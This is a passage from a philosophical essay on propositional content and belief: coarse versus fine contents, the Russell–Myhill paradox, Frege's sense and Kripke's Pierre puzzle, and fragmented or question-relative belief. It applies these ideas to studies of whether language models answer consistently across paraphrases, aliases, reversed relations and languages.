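Williamson's broader charge is overfitting. A scientist can make an equation fit a set of measurements almost perfectly by adding adjustable terms, but if some measurements are wrong, the equation fits the errors too and tends to predict new measurements badly. In philosophy, judgements about which sentences are true or say the same thing serve as the measurements. Williamson argues that some of these judgements come from unreliable rules of thumb, and that philosophers who invent finer contents to accommodate them all are fitting their theories to errors.

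Berto responds that a theory can also underfit if it leaves out good data to stay simple. He accepts that judgements about "because" can mislead us. "Vera is a vixen because Vera is a female fox" sounds better than the reverse, perhaps only because "female fox" is more familiar than "vixen". But this does not explain why "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" seem to mean different things, since they are equally long and familiar and nobody is using one to explain the other. A defender of fine contents needs only one pair of equivalent sentences that really differ in content, so Williamson has to explain away every apparent example.

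Berto also contrasts these judgements with known illusions. Many people judge that a woman called Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, but they usually see their mistake once someone explains it. No similar explanation convinces people that "2 + 2 = 4" and "equilateral triangles are equiangular" say the same thing.

Williamson accepts that the sentences differ in what they are about, but he attributes this difference to the sentences and not to their content. Berto's best reply is that a defender of coarse contents must still explain how people judge the topics of sentences they have never heard before, presumably by working them out from the topics of the parts. Berto suspects that a complete explanation would itself be a theory of meaning, and no simpler than his own. Williamson answers that we need a psychology of how people interpret one another in any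 case, so the coarse account needs no extra theory to explain these judgments.

The charge of overfitting applies to some constructions more than others. With unrestricted impossible worlds, the truth of A and of B no longer determines the truth of "A and B", which has to be specified separately. Williamson accepts that truthmaker semantics is much less flexible, but objects that in its fuller versions what makes a sentence false is partly independent of what makes it true. If a teacher has explained exactly what would make a foreign sentence true, it would be strange to complain that the teacher had left out what would make it false.

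Fine proposes that for simple sentences the verifiers determine the falsifiers, through a relation of exclusion between states. A patch's being red exactly excludes its being green, but its being red and round does not exactly exclude its being green, because the shape is irrelevant. Exclusion is an addition to the theory, but Fine compares it to the set of possible worlds, which defenders of coarse contents also take as given. A theorist may not adjust either one to fit each new example.

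Coarse contents have another advantage for anyone interested in credences. Williamson points out that probability theory assigns numbers to sets of outcomes, which have the same mathematical structure as sets of possible worlds. Within that framework, necessarily equivalent claims get equal credences. Someone who gives such claims different credences because their topics differ needs new rules for combining credences.

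### The Russell–Myhill paradox

Natural assumptions about structured propositions lead to a contradiction, which is a more serious problem than overfitting. Russell discovered the contradiction in 1902, and John Myhill rediscovered it in 1958. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell-Myhill Paradox* sets out the derivation.

For any class *m* of propositions, there seems to be a proposition, E(*m*), that every proposition in *m* is true. E(*m*) may itself be in *m*, as when *m* contains all propositions, or not, as when *m* is empty. Let *w* be the class of every proposition that is E(*m*) for some class *m* that does not contain it, and let *r* be E(*w*). Is *r* in *w*?

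1. Suppose that *r* is in *w*. Then *r* is E(*m*) for some class *m* that does not contain *r*.
2. But *r* is also E(*w*), so E(*m*) and E(*w*) are the same proposition.
3. If two general claims are the same structured proposition, so are their instances. So "if *r* is in *m*, *r* is true" is the same proposition as "if *r* is in *w*, *r* is true".
4. If two conditionals are the same structured proposition, so are their "if" parts. So "*r* is in *m*" is the same proposition as "*r* is in *w*".
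5. By step 1, *r* is not in *m*. So *r* is not in *w*, which contradicts the supposition.
6. Suppose instead that *r* is not in *w*. Then *r* is E(*w*), and *w* does not contain it. That is the condition for being in *w*, so *r* is in *w* after all.

The underlying problem is that structure seems to give every class of propositions its own proposition, which would require at least as many propositions as classes. But Georg Cantor proved that any collection has more classes of members than members. Three propositions, for instance, form eight classes.

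Coarse contents avoid the paradox because different classes can give the same proposition. The four worlds of the black-and-white photograph form 16 sets, so there are 16 propositions but 65,536 classes of propositions. The class containing A and B gives the same proposition as the class containing only "A and B", because A and B are both true in exactly the worlds where "A and B" is true. Steps 3 and 4 then fail. Finer contents can avoid the paradox in the same way, provided that they don't distinguish every class. The two-part account would face the paradox if, for example, the topic of E(*m*) were always the class *m* itself.

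Giving up classes does not avoid the contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives it using properties of propositions instead, so a defender of structured propositions has to restrict something other than classes.

Russell's own solution was to sort propositions into orders. A claim about all propositions of one order belongs to a higher order, so E(*w*) is never among the propositions it is about, and the question of whether *r* is in *w* does not arise. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead justified this with the principle that "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox*. This means that nobody can say anything about all propositions at once, including that each of them is true or false. Kurt Gödel objected that the principle is poorly motivated for things that exist independently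 of our definitions. W. V. Quine pointed out that we can legitimately pick out the most typical Yale man by using averages that include his own scores.

Fine's restriction to basic operations answers Williamson's argument about double negation, but Fine acknowledges that it may not be enough to avoid the paradox. If one of the basic operations could conjoin any number of propositions at once, different classes of propositions would have different conjunctions, and the paradox would return. Peter Fritz and coauthors show that one restricted version of the claim that propositions are structured becomes inconsistent once the language can be used to talk about several propositions together. They allow that a restricted claim might still be useful for beliefs and other attitudes.

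Others restrict what exists. Bacon (2022), in *A Theory of Structured Propositions*, keeps structure without using orders by denying common assumptions about which properties and relations we can build. This lets him deny that every formula that seems to define a property does. Kment, in *Russell-Myhill and Grounding*, rejects some of the assumptions about what exists by appealing to which things depend on which others, but has not yet extended this to every version of the paradox. These proposals suggest that structured propositions can be consistent, though the simple picture of contents built like sentences needs restrictions.

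### How fine is fine enough

Defenders of fine contents also need to say where the distinctions stop. Jespersen and Duží describe a puzzle from Benson Mates about the synonyms "chew" and "masticate". Nobody doubts that whoever believes that someone chews believes that someone chews, but a person might well doubt that whoever believes that someone chews believes that someone masticates. If every such difference in what people accept requires a difference in content, then even perfect synonyms have different contents.

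There may be no single correct degree of fineness for contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "Lois Lane knows that …" with "… because Clark Kent loves the Guggenheim Museum". Lois knows that Clark Kent is in New York without knowing that Superman is, although they are the same man. The "because" phrase does not distinguish between the two names, since whatever explains where Clark Kent is also explains where Superman is. But it does distinguish "Clark Kent loves the museum" from "it is true that Clark Kent loves the museum", because his loving it explains only the latter. The "knows" phrase does not distinguish these, since Lois knows one if and only if she knows the other. Each phrase draws a distinction that the other misses, so a theory of content that suits explanation may not suit knowledge or belief.

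How finely we should distinguish contents also depends on our purpose. We may need to separate "A and B" from "B and A" to describe everything a limited thinker might fail to notice, but we should probably treat them as the same when describing what people say. Jespersen and Duží accept that a theory may use more than one standard, but insist that it limit how finely it distinguishes contents. Without such a limit, we cannot use the theory to determine which sentences may safely replace each other in a report of what someone believes.

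Williamson observes that a defender of fine contents can always avoid inconsistency by modelling them more closely on sentences, since a true theory of grammar is consistent. But the contents then become "glorified sentences". English has words for "a" and "the" and most Slavic languages do not, so even a careful translation might express a different proposition. In the extreme case, every sentence has its own content, so "Schnee ist weiss" and "snow is white" differ in content, and nobody can ask a language model the same question in different words.

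## One fact under different names, wordings and languages

Whether a tester can ask the same question in different words depends partly on what a name contributes to the content of a sentence. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus. Anyone who understands "the morning star is the morning star" can see that it is true, but people had to discover that the morning star is the evening star. Frege asked in 1892 how the two sentences could differ in this way. If a name contributes only the thing it stands for, both sentences mean just that Venus is Venus, and we should learn nothing new from either.

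### Frege's answer and its rival

Frege held that an expression has a sense as well as a reference. The reference is the thing the expression stands for, and the sense includes a way of thinking of that thing, called a mode of presentation. "The morning star" presents Venus as a bright body visible before sunrise, and "the evening star" as one visible after sunset. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) explains that people who grasp two expressions with the same sense can tell without investigation that both stand for the same thing. If the senses differ, learning that the expressions stand for the same thing adds to what people know.

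Fregeans hold that the content of a belief is made up of senses, and that two sentences differ in content if someone who understands both could rationally accept one and reject the other.

The rival view, usually traced to John Stuart Mill, is that a proper name contributes only its bearer to the content of a sentence. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both Venus. On this view, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" have the same content, so Ana cannot believe one without believing the other. Yet if Ana accepts only the first sentence, it sounds false to say "Ana believes that Phosphorus is bright".

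Nathan Salmon, who defends the bearer-only view, replies that the report is true but misleading, because it wrongly suggests that Ana would accept the sentence in those words. Similarly, "some of the guests left" is true but misleading if all of them left. Salmon adds that people believe a content under a "guise", and that Ana may accept it under one guise and reject it under another. Guises play much the same role as modes of presentation, but Salmon treats them as part of how Ana believes something, not what she believes. If Ana says that Hesperus is bright and Phosphorus is not, Salmon has to say that she believes a content and its negation. A Fregean can say that her beliefs have different contents and that she has only failed to realize that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

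The coarse account gives the same result as the bearer-only view here if, as Saul Kripke argued, a name refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" are then true in the same worlds.

### Kripke's Pierre

Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) poses a problem for all these views with the case of Pierre, which Oved, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2024) retell in *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science of the Mind*. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a beautiful city called Londres and says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to a run-down part of London, picks up English from his neighbours and rejects "London is pretty". He still believes that Londres is pretty, because he never realises that the two names refer to the same city.

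Kripke used two principles to work out what Pierre believes:

- *Disquotation*: if a normal speaker, on reflection, sincerely accepts a sentence, the speaker believes what it says.
- *Translation*: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into another language is true as well.

Pierre sincerely accepts "Londres est jolie", so by disquotation the French sentence "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty. But he also sincerely accepts "London is not pretty", so by disquotation in English he believes that London is not pretty. He therefore has contradictory beliefs. Yet Pierre may be an excellent logician, and logic alone would not show him his mistake, because he would need to learn that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

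The argument never swaps one name for another inside an English sentence. Kripke concluded that we can't simply blame such puzzles on the bearer-only view, because ordinary ways of reporting beliefs already produce them.

On the coarse account, no possible world fits both of Pierre's beliefs. If he has a single belief state, it contains no worlds, so he believes everything. Stalnaker avoids this by describing Pierre's worlds as ones that contain two cities, a pretty one called "Londres" and an ugly one called "London". This fits Pierre's behaviour well, but then we cannot straightforwardly tell from "Pierre believes that London is pretty" which worlds he has in mind.

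Most of the finer accounts don't help either, because "Londres est jolie" and "London is pretty" have the same subject matter and the same state of the city makes both true. Frege's account does separate them, since Pierre thinks of London in two ways. But then the two sentences don't have quite the same content for Pierre, although any translator would use one for the other. Kripke also described a man, Peter, who hears of Paderewski the pianist and later of Paderewski the politician, and takes them for two people. Peter can accept and reject the same English sentence, so a Fregean has to allow one name to have two senses for one speaker.

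Oved and colleagues suggest describing each representation in Pierre's mind, including its causes and connections, instead of asking whether he has "the belief that London is pretty". Pierre has two representations of London, one from hearsay and one from living there. Describing them this way may cover all there is to know about Pierre, but a test of coherence still needs a rule for deciding whether two such representations contradict each other.

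People who test language models rely on versions of both principles. They take a "yes" as a stated belief, and they treat a translated question as the same question.

### What could be a mode of presentation in a model

The simplest candidate for a mode of presentation is the tokens that spell a name. "London" and "Londres" consist of different tokens, which fits Pierre's two ways of thinking of the city. But "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee" also consist of different tokens, and they hardly present the novelist in two ways. Tokens also can't distinguish Peter's two ways of thinking of Paderewski, because both involve the same name.

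Another candidate is the set of contexts in which the model learned a name. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes the long-standing idea in linguistics that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. If the training text was favorable about the city under the name "Londres" and unfavorable under the name "London", a model might associate different things with the two names, much as Pierre does. But unlike Pierre, a multilingual model has probably also been trained on many texts that translate one name as the other.

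Internal vectors look more promising. Just as a model's vectors for "bat" come to depend on the surrounding words, its vectors for "Paderewski" could differ between a sentence about a concert and one about a parliament. But a name will have slightly different vectors in almost any two sentences, so someone has to decide how large a difference amounts to a new mode of presentation. Frege's test would be whether a rational thinker could accept one sentence and reject the other, but applying it to a model would mean relying on the model's mixed answers, which modes of presentation were supposed to explain.

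The analogy with Pierre also fails in a more important way. Pierre lacks one piece of information, and once he learns that Londres is London, he will reconsider everything he believes about both. A model may have that information and not use it. It may translate "Londres" as "London" whenever someone asks, yet answer questions about the city differently depending on which name they use.

Oved and colleagues would reject the analogy. They argue that language models do not treat text as caused by anything outside themselves, and so do not represent things. If they are right, a conflict between a model's stated beliefs cannot come from two ways of thinking about the same city.

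The table shows how the three views treat the pairs of sentences that experimenters have used.

| Pair | Coarse | Bearer-only | Fregean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same names in a new phrasing | same content | same, unless the phrasing changes the structure | normally the same |
| Two names for one person | same | same | may differ |
| A sentence and its translation | same | same | may differ, as for Pierre |
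| One fact stated from either end | same | same if a relation and its converse are one | probably the same |

### Paraphrases

Ohmer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase simple factual questions, then asked it both versions. They also asked the original question twice, to see how often the answer changed by chance. For questions about Olympic medals in downhill skiing, GPT-3.5 gave matching answers 88.9% of the time when the wording stayed the same, but only 61.5% when it changed. When asked who won the women's bronze in 1988, it named Brigitte Oertli for the original question and Karin Dedler for the paraphrase.

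Both versions of a question used the same names, so the mismatch can't be explained by the model not knowing that two names refer to the same thing. On all three views, the model gave incompatible answers to essentially the same question, but it's less clear whether it held two contradictory beliefs. It got fewer than 38% of the skiing questions right, so many of its answers were probably guesses, and the wording influenced which guess it made.

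More recent models seem much less sensitive to phrasing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each question was phrased once in words close to the source article and once more naturally. In 104 statistical comparisons, phrasing had no significant effect on overall performance. This shows that rewording does not generally make questions harder, but not that a model gives the same answer to both versions of a question. A model could do equally well on both phrasings while knowing different facts under each.

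Huang's questions about approving and opposing an action tested something different, because "I approve" and "I oppose" are contraries, not two wordings of one claim.

### Two names for one person

In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) collected 15,888 pairs of names for the same thing from Wikipedia's redirects, which take readers from an alternative name to the main article. They then asked 13 models the same question under each name. Pythia-12B, an older open model, answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

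In a pilot with 14,489 pairs, changing the name changed whether Pythia-12B was right in 23.7% of cases. Most of these changes were from right to wrong. Of the 7,106 questions it answered correctly under the main name, it got about 40% wrong under the alternative. In the main study, models handled changes in spelling and punctuation well, but did worse with aliases and abbreviations. Initialisms such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially hard. Larger models were often more consistent, but none was perfectly so. The newest models tested were from the generation of Qwen 3 and GPT-4o-mini, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in today's best models.

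On the coarse and bearer-only views, "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" have the same content. On Frege's view, their contents may differ, and a model that didn't know Jack Back is Guetta's pseudonym would be ignorant, not incoherent. But even on the bearer-only view, the two answers about Guetta, DJ and actor, don't contradict each other, because someone can be both. Two different answers about his city of birth would. Nishida and colleagues counted changes between right and wrong answers, not contradictions, and they counted two wrong answers as consistent even if the answers were incompatible.

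To test whether Pythia-12B knows that two names belong together, Nishida and colleagues asked it questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered yes for 33% of the true pairs and 29% of the false ones, so it could barely tell them apart. This supports ignorance as an explanation, but the model mostly answered no, so it may simply be bad at yes-or-no questions.

The training data suggest that the model connected some of what it learned about a person under different names. Its answers were more accurate the more often the text mentioned the person, counting all their names, even after the researchers allowed for how common the particular name was. These correlations were weak, but they are hard to explain if the model learned about "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" as though they were two people.

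### The same fact in reverse

A model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model may be able to answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club), but not which famous band played its first gig there. Berglund and colleagues named this effect the "reversal curse".

In the general form, a model learns that A stands in relation R to B, and someone then asks it what stands in that relation to B. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two terms may not give a valid test, since "a cat is an animal" doesn't imply that an animal is a cat. The reversed sentence has to use the converse relation, as "the Boardwalk hosted Oasis's first gig" does.

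Those two sentences about Oasis are true in the same worlds, so they share a coarse content. On the bearer-only view, they share a content if "played at" and "hosted" stand for the same relation. Russell answered the same question about "above" and "below" both ways. Frege thought that an active sentence and its passive counterpart have the same core content, and someone who understands both sentences about Oasis could hardly accept one and reject the other. Both sentences use the same names for the band and the club, so the model is not in Pierre's position.

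The effect persists in recent models but has become smaller and easier to overcome. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing detail when given the opening of the source article. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. With reasoning switched on, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for nine.

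This looks like a failure of recall rather than a contradiction. Failing to name the band isn't the same as denying that it was Oasis, and the model tends to choose "Oasis" when it is among the options. Multiple choice is easier, since a model can sometimes eliminate wrong options, but that alone wouldn't explain why reverse questions are no longer harder than forward ones.

It is less clear that the model stores a single fact which it can retrieve in either direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the reversal effect. These methods worked only if the training also made the model predict the first term from the second. The internal representations suggested that the model had stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, its answers could agree because it had learned the fact twice, and an observer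 could not distinguish this from a single stored fact by the answers alone.

### The same question in another language

Translating a factual question still disrupts models' answers more than paraphrasing it does. The benchmark *ECLeKTic* (2025) takes questions from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages and translates the questions into the other eleven. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on it without web search. When Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly in the article's language, it also answered correctly in the other languages 78% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.7.

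Bajpai and colleagues found that newer models had almost closed the gap between languages in mathematics, but had made much less progress in recalling facts. Across all the models, the success rate on factual questions in a second language was about 79% of the rate in the original language if both used the same script, and 62% if they did not. Script made almost no difference in mathematics. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) also report, in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, that consistency varies with script and language family. Since factual questions depend on recognising particular people and places, this pattern suggests that names account for much of the gap in factual recall.

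A wrong answer in the second language could mean that the model firmly believes something else in that language, as Pierre does, or that it is unsure. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that the model is usually unsure. They asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each question ten times in each language and combined the answers. For about 90% of the *ECLeKTic* questions, the combined answers in the two languages were as close to each other as differently worded correct answers would be.

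Asked when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was founded, Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi, while its answers in other languages were spread around that year. An average near 1992 doesn't show that the model favoured 1992, since at temperature 0 it always answered 1986, according to Piratla and colleagues. Still, if most errors are scattered like this, they are poor evidence that the model has a settled belief contradicting the one in Hindi.

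*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) defines consistency as the share of claims a model judges correctly in English that it also judges correctly in another language. The measure excludes mistakes the model makes in both languages, so that repeating them can't raise its score. That makes sense for measuring accuracy, but a test of coherence should count these cases as agreement, because a model that makes the same mistake in every language is coherent.

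A model's answers may also agree across languages because it learned the fact separately in each, just as it may learn a fact separately in each direction. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, took a small model trained on English and trained it further on Persian. They then tested it on questions with five possible answers, such as where Albert Einstein died. Of the facts it got right in English, it got 59.7% right in Persian. When they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the person or thing in question from the training text, the figure fell to 39.9%. A model with no Persian training scored 27.5%. Removing a similar amount of other text made no difference, so the drop came from losing those particular sentences.

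Putting the names back in neutral sentences that didn't state the facts lowered the score slightly, to 35.6%. Familiarity with the Persian name was evidently not enough for the model to connect the name to what it had learned in English. On the bearer-only view, the model failed to recognise a content that it accepted in English. On Frege's view, it may not have known that the English and Persian names stood for one person, which is Pierre's situation. With 572 million parameters, though, this model is tiny by current standards, and larger ones may connect names better.

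The closest parallel to Pierre comes from Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.5, two documents about the same subject, one in English and one in another language such as French or Korean. The facts were too recent for the models to have learned in training. In one condition, only the non-English document contained the answer. In another, the researchers altered the English document to give a different answer from the non-English one. They asked the models the same question in each language.

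When the documents disagreed, the models tended to follow the one in the language of the question, so a model, like Pierre, could say one thing in French and another in English. Ignorance of who the names stand for doesn't explain this well, at least for the commercial models. When only the French document contained the answer, they generally found it even if the question was in English, so they could connect the names across languages. The open models did so less reliably, with gaps of 12 to 18 percentage points between the languages.

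If the answers state beliefs, the commercial models therefore contradicted themselves according to the coarse and bearer-only views, and a Fregean has little reason to excuse them. The models may not have believed either answer, since each may only have been reporting what one document says. But they could have told the user that the documents disagree, which would have been correct in both languages.

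## Beliefs divided into fragments or tied to questions

A defender of coarse contents can describe the models in Ki and colleagues' experiment without making the contents finer. They can say that a model has two belief states, one guiding its answers in French and the other its answers in English. Philosophers call such states fragments.

### Several maps for one believer

Lewis, who developed this idea along with Stalnaker, used himself as an example. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, though no possible world fits all three beliefs.

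In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how Lewis might have behaved when asked which way is north. On Nassau Street he points across the street, but on the train he points along the tracks. In both places he says that the street and the railway are parallel. Egan explains this with two maps, one on which both run east–west and one on which both run north–south. Each map is consistent and closed under entailment, and Lewis uses one or the other depending on where he is. In Lewis's words, his beliefs appear "now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

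In some places Lewis acted as if one possible layout of Princeton were correct, and elsewhere he acted as if another were. Adding impossible worlds to a single belief state would not explain this behaviour. As Egan points out, Lewis did not act like someone who thought Princeton had an impossible layout, and it is hard to say how such a person would act.

Fragments can also explain why people fail to use what they know. Egan describes Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but answers "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. If she has a single high credence that it was Gretl, it is puzzling that she can't produce the name, and if she has a low one, it is puzzling that she says yes.

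*Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) gives an example of how closure fails across fragments. Someone's weather fragment contains the belief that it is raining, and their football fragment contains the belief that if it is raining, AC Milan's game is off.

| World | In the weather fragment | In the football fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, game off | yes | yes |
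| Rain, game on | yes | no |
| No rain, game off | no | yes |
| No rain, game on | no | yes |

On Stalnaker's rule, people believe whatever is true in every world of at least one of their fragments, so this person believes both premises. They don't believe the conjunction of the premises, because it is true only in the top row and each fragment includes other rows. They also don't believe that the game is off, because each fragment includes a world where it is on. If they combined the fragments, only the top row would remain, and they would conclude that the game is off.

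Many-premise closure can therefore fail, but one-premise closure still holds, because if A is true throughout a fragment, so is everything A entails. For the same reason, a model that believes A also believes anything equivalent to A. Suppose one fragment guides a model's yes to the question about the cup, and another guides its no to the question about the dog. On Stalnaker's rule, the model then believes that the cup is to the right of the dog and also believes that it isn't. Dividing the believer into fragments explains how this can happen, but it does not make the beliefs consistent as a whole. Lewis counted disagreements between fragments as inconsistencies.

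A list of someone's fragments also doesn't specify when each one is in use. Someone could have the same two maps as Lewis but use each one where he uses the other. Pairing fragments with situations isn't enough either, because different fragments can guide different actions at the same moment. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a shrewd but inarticulate chess player who plays expertly while giving his friends terrible advice. One fragment guides his moves while another guides his advice.

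### Credences that depend on the choice

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a theory of decisions. They start with a problem for standard decision theory. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a difficult logic problem in the next few seconds, but Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note. It is obviously reasonable for Watson to look at the note. Yet the standard theory gives him a credence of 1 in every logical truth, including the solution, so it implies that he would gain nothing by looking.

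We could allow Watson's credences to be incoherent, but some incoherence is still unreasonable. For example, someone who understands "and" should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. However, Elga and Rayo show that credences face the same problem as impossible worlds that respect obvious steps. If cr(A₁) ≤ cr(A₂) ≤ … ≤ cr(Aₙ) along a proof, then cr(A₁) ≤ cr(Aₙ), however long the proof is.

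Their solution is to give a person several credence functions, each tied to a choice condition. Consider someone trying to complete the crossword entry "_ _ _ _ M T". They know how to spell "dreamt", but the word doesn't come to mind. An access table represents their state:

| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word with that spelling |
|---|---|
| Solving the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | high |
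| Solving the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | low |

Each row is an ordinary probability function over possible worlds. A person in a given condition should choose the option with the highest expected utility according to that condition's row.

To rule out silly mistakes, Elga and Rayo require local coherence. Write *P*(A) for the credence that sentence A is true. For any sentences A and B that the person is attending to:

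*P*(not A) = 1 − *P*(A)

*P*(A or B) = *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B)

*P*(A and B) ≤ *P*(A)

The credences in the row need not respect such relations among sentences the person is not attending to. This is possible because the credences are about which sentences are true, as in Stalnaker's metalinguistic reply, and people use "and" differently in some possible worlds.

Suppose that one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if this sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

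((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

If Watson's credence in the sentence is above 5%, he should expect to profit. But "(S and not W) or S" is equivalent to S, and "(S and W) or W" is equivalent to W, so the sentence is true only if it is sunny, it is windy, and it is not both, which is impossible. As Watson attends to each part, he gains information about how the connectives work there, and every row of his table is updated with this information. By the end, his credence is 0 and he declines the bet. Elga and Rayo also treat each decision about what to think about next as a choice that Watson can assess by its expected utility.

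Elga and Rayo attribute to someone whichever beliefs and desires would lead to roughly the same behaviour as that person's whole table. They do not use Stalnaker's rule for what someone believes. In the lower row of the crossword table, the credence that "dreamt" does not have that spelling is high, but the puzzle solver plainly doesn't believe this. On Elga and Rayo's approach, the model that said yes about the cup and no about the dog need not have two contradictory beliefs. It may have neither belief if no settled belief predicts its answers well.

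### Omniscience within a fragment

Fragments can explain why someone fails to put two pieces of information together. Bjerring and Tang argue that they cannot explain why someone who has everything in one place still misses a consequence. For the sake of argument, they grant the metalinguistic reply. Suppose a logic student knows all of the following within one fragment:

1. "It is raining" is true.
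2. "If it is raining, the game is off" is true.
3. Whenever "A" and "if A, then B" are true, "B" is true.

The closure problem Stalnaker raised then returns within the fragment. The student knows that "the game is off" is true, and knows the same of every other sentence that can be derived from the premises with the rule. Bjerring and Tang point out that two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to derive extremely complicated conclusions.

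A defender of fragments could say that nobody ever holds such premises and rules in the same fragment, which Bjerring and Tang call extreme fragmentation. But then we could not predict even the simplest inferences. Someone could know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and still not conclude that it has many fountains.

Another reply is that the student knows the rule in general but fails to see that it applies to these sentences. This happens when people can't make out the logical form of a complicated formula, but Bjerring and Tang describe a student who understands each sentence.

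Elga and Rayo could avoid the result by limiting each row's information about how the connectives apply to the sentences the person is attending to. Someone attending to S₁, S₂ and "S₁ and S₂" might then not see that "S₂ and (S₁ and S₂)" follows. Bjerring and Tang find this implausible, since the person already has all the parts of the new sentence in mind. First-year logic students also learn the general rules, so a theory should be compatible with people knowing them.

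The best response may be that knowing a rule mainly means being able to apply it one step at a time. But students can also state the rule and explain why it holds, which suggests they have the general information too. If so, a limit on how many steps they can take explains their ignorance better than fragmented beliefs do.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

Yalcin (2008), in *Modality and Inquiry*, proposes that states of belief are relative to an inquiry, which divides the possible worlds into groups. The question "What month is it?" puts all the July worlds in one group, and "What date is it?" divides that group by day. On this view, to believe something is to hold an answer to a question, and the answer rules out some of the groups.

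Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, ties beliefs to questions to explain how they guide choices. Juliet comes home to a note saying that somebody called. She can read only the last four digits of the caller's number, 6300, but she recognises it as Romeo's and goes to see him. When nobody answers the door, she tries to call him from a phone booth, dials 212-529 and can't remember the rest. At home she had an answer to "Whose number ends in 6300?", but in the booth she needed an answer to "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?". On Hoek's account, a belief guides only the choices that raise the question it answers. A choice raises a question if each complete answer settles how every option would turn out.

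Hoek's account keeps two kinds of closure. One question contains another if every complete answer to the first settles the second. For example, "What is the date?" contains "What month is it?"

- If you believe an answer to a question, you also believe whatever it implies about any question it contains. Someone who believes that today is 5 July believes that the month is July.
- If you have beliefs about a question and about a smaller question it contains, you combine them in your answer to the larger one.

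You can fail to believe other consequences of your beliefs. In Hoek's example, Mandy guesses that Michigan had about 150 murders last year. When someone mentions Detroit, she says that Detroit alone had over 200, so Michigan's total must be higher. What she knew about Detroit entailed that Michigan had over 200 murders, but neither the question about Detroit nor the question about Michigan contains the other, so she could believe the answer to one without believing the answer to the other. This is a failure of one-premise closure. Hoek based the case on an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in which the median estimate was 200 murders for Detroit and 100 for Michigan, although different students gave the estimates for the city and the state.

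If someone had told Mandy that Michigan had 120 murders and she had accepted it, her beliefs would have been inconsistent with each other, though no single belief would have been a contradiction. She can avoid this by forming a view on the combined question of how many murders there were in Detroit and how many in Michigan. The link between the two figures holds in every possible world, so learning it rules out no possibilities. But once she has made the connection, news about Detroit will also change her estimate for Michigan.

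A defender of fine contents could say more simply that Mandy believed the Detroit content but not the Michigan one. Hoek objects that this would not explain her guess. On the usual view, people avoid an option if some alternative would turn out better in every case where their belief is true. If Detroit had over 200 murders, "around 200" is closer to Michigan's total than "around 150". So her belief about Detroit should have ruled out the guess of 150, even if she had no separate belief about Michigan.

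If A entails B, believing A already rules out every option that believing B would rule out. Deduction could then give people new beliefs but never change what they do. Hoek concludes that we have to revise our account of how belief guides action, and his argument does show that finer contents alone are not enough. A defender of fine contents could add that a belief guides action only when it comes to mind in the right form, but then this restriction, more than the fine contents, would explain how deduction changes what people do.

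In *Idle Questions*, Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal argue that Hoek still keeps too much closure. Chip can answer "107" at once when a bank teller asks for his security code. Every possible code is either prime or not, so "What is the code?" contains "Is the code prime?". Hoek's rule therefore still implies that Chip believes his code is prime.

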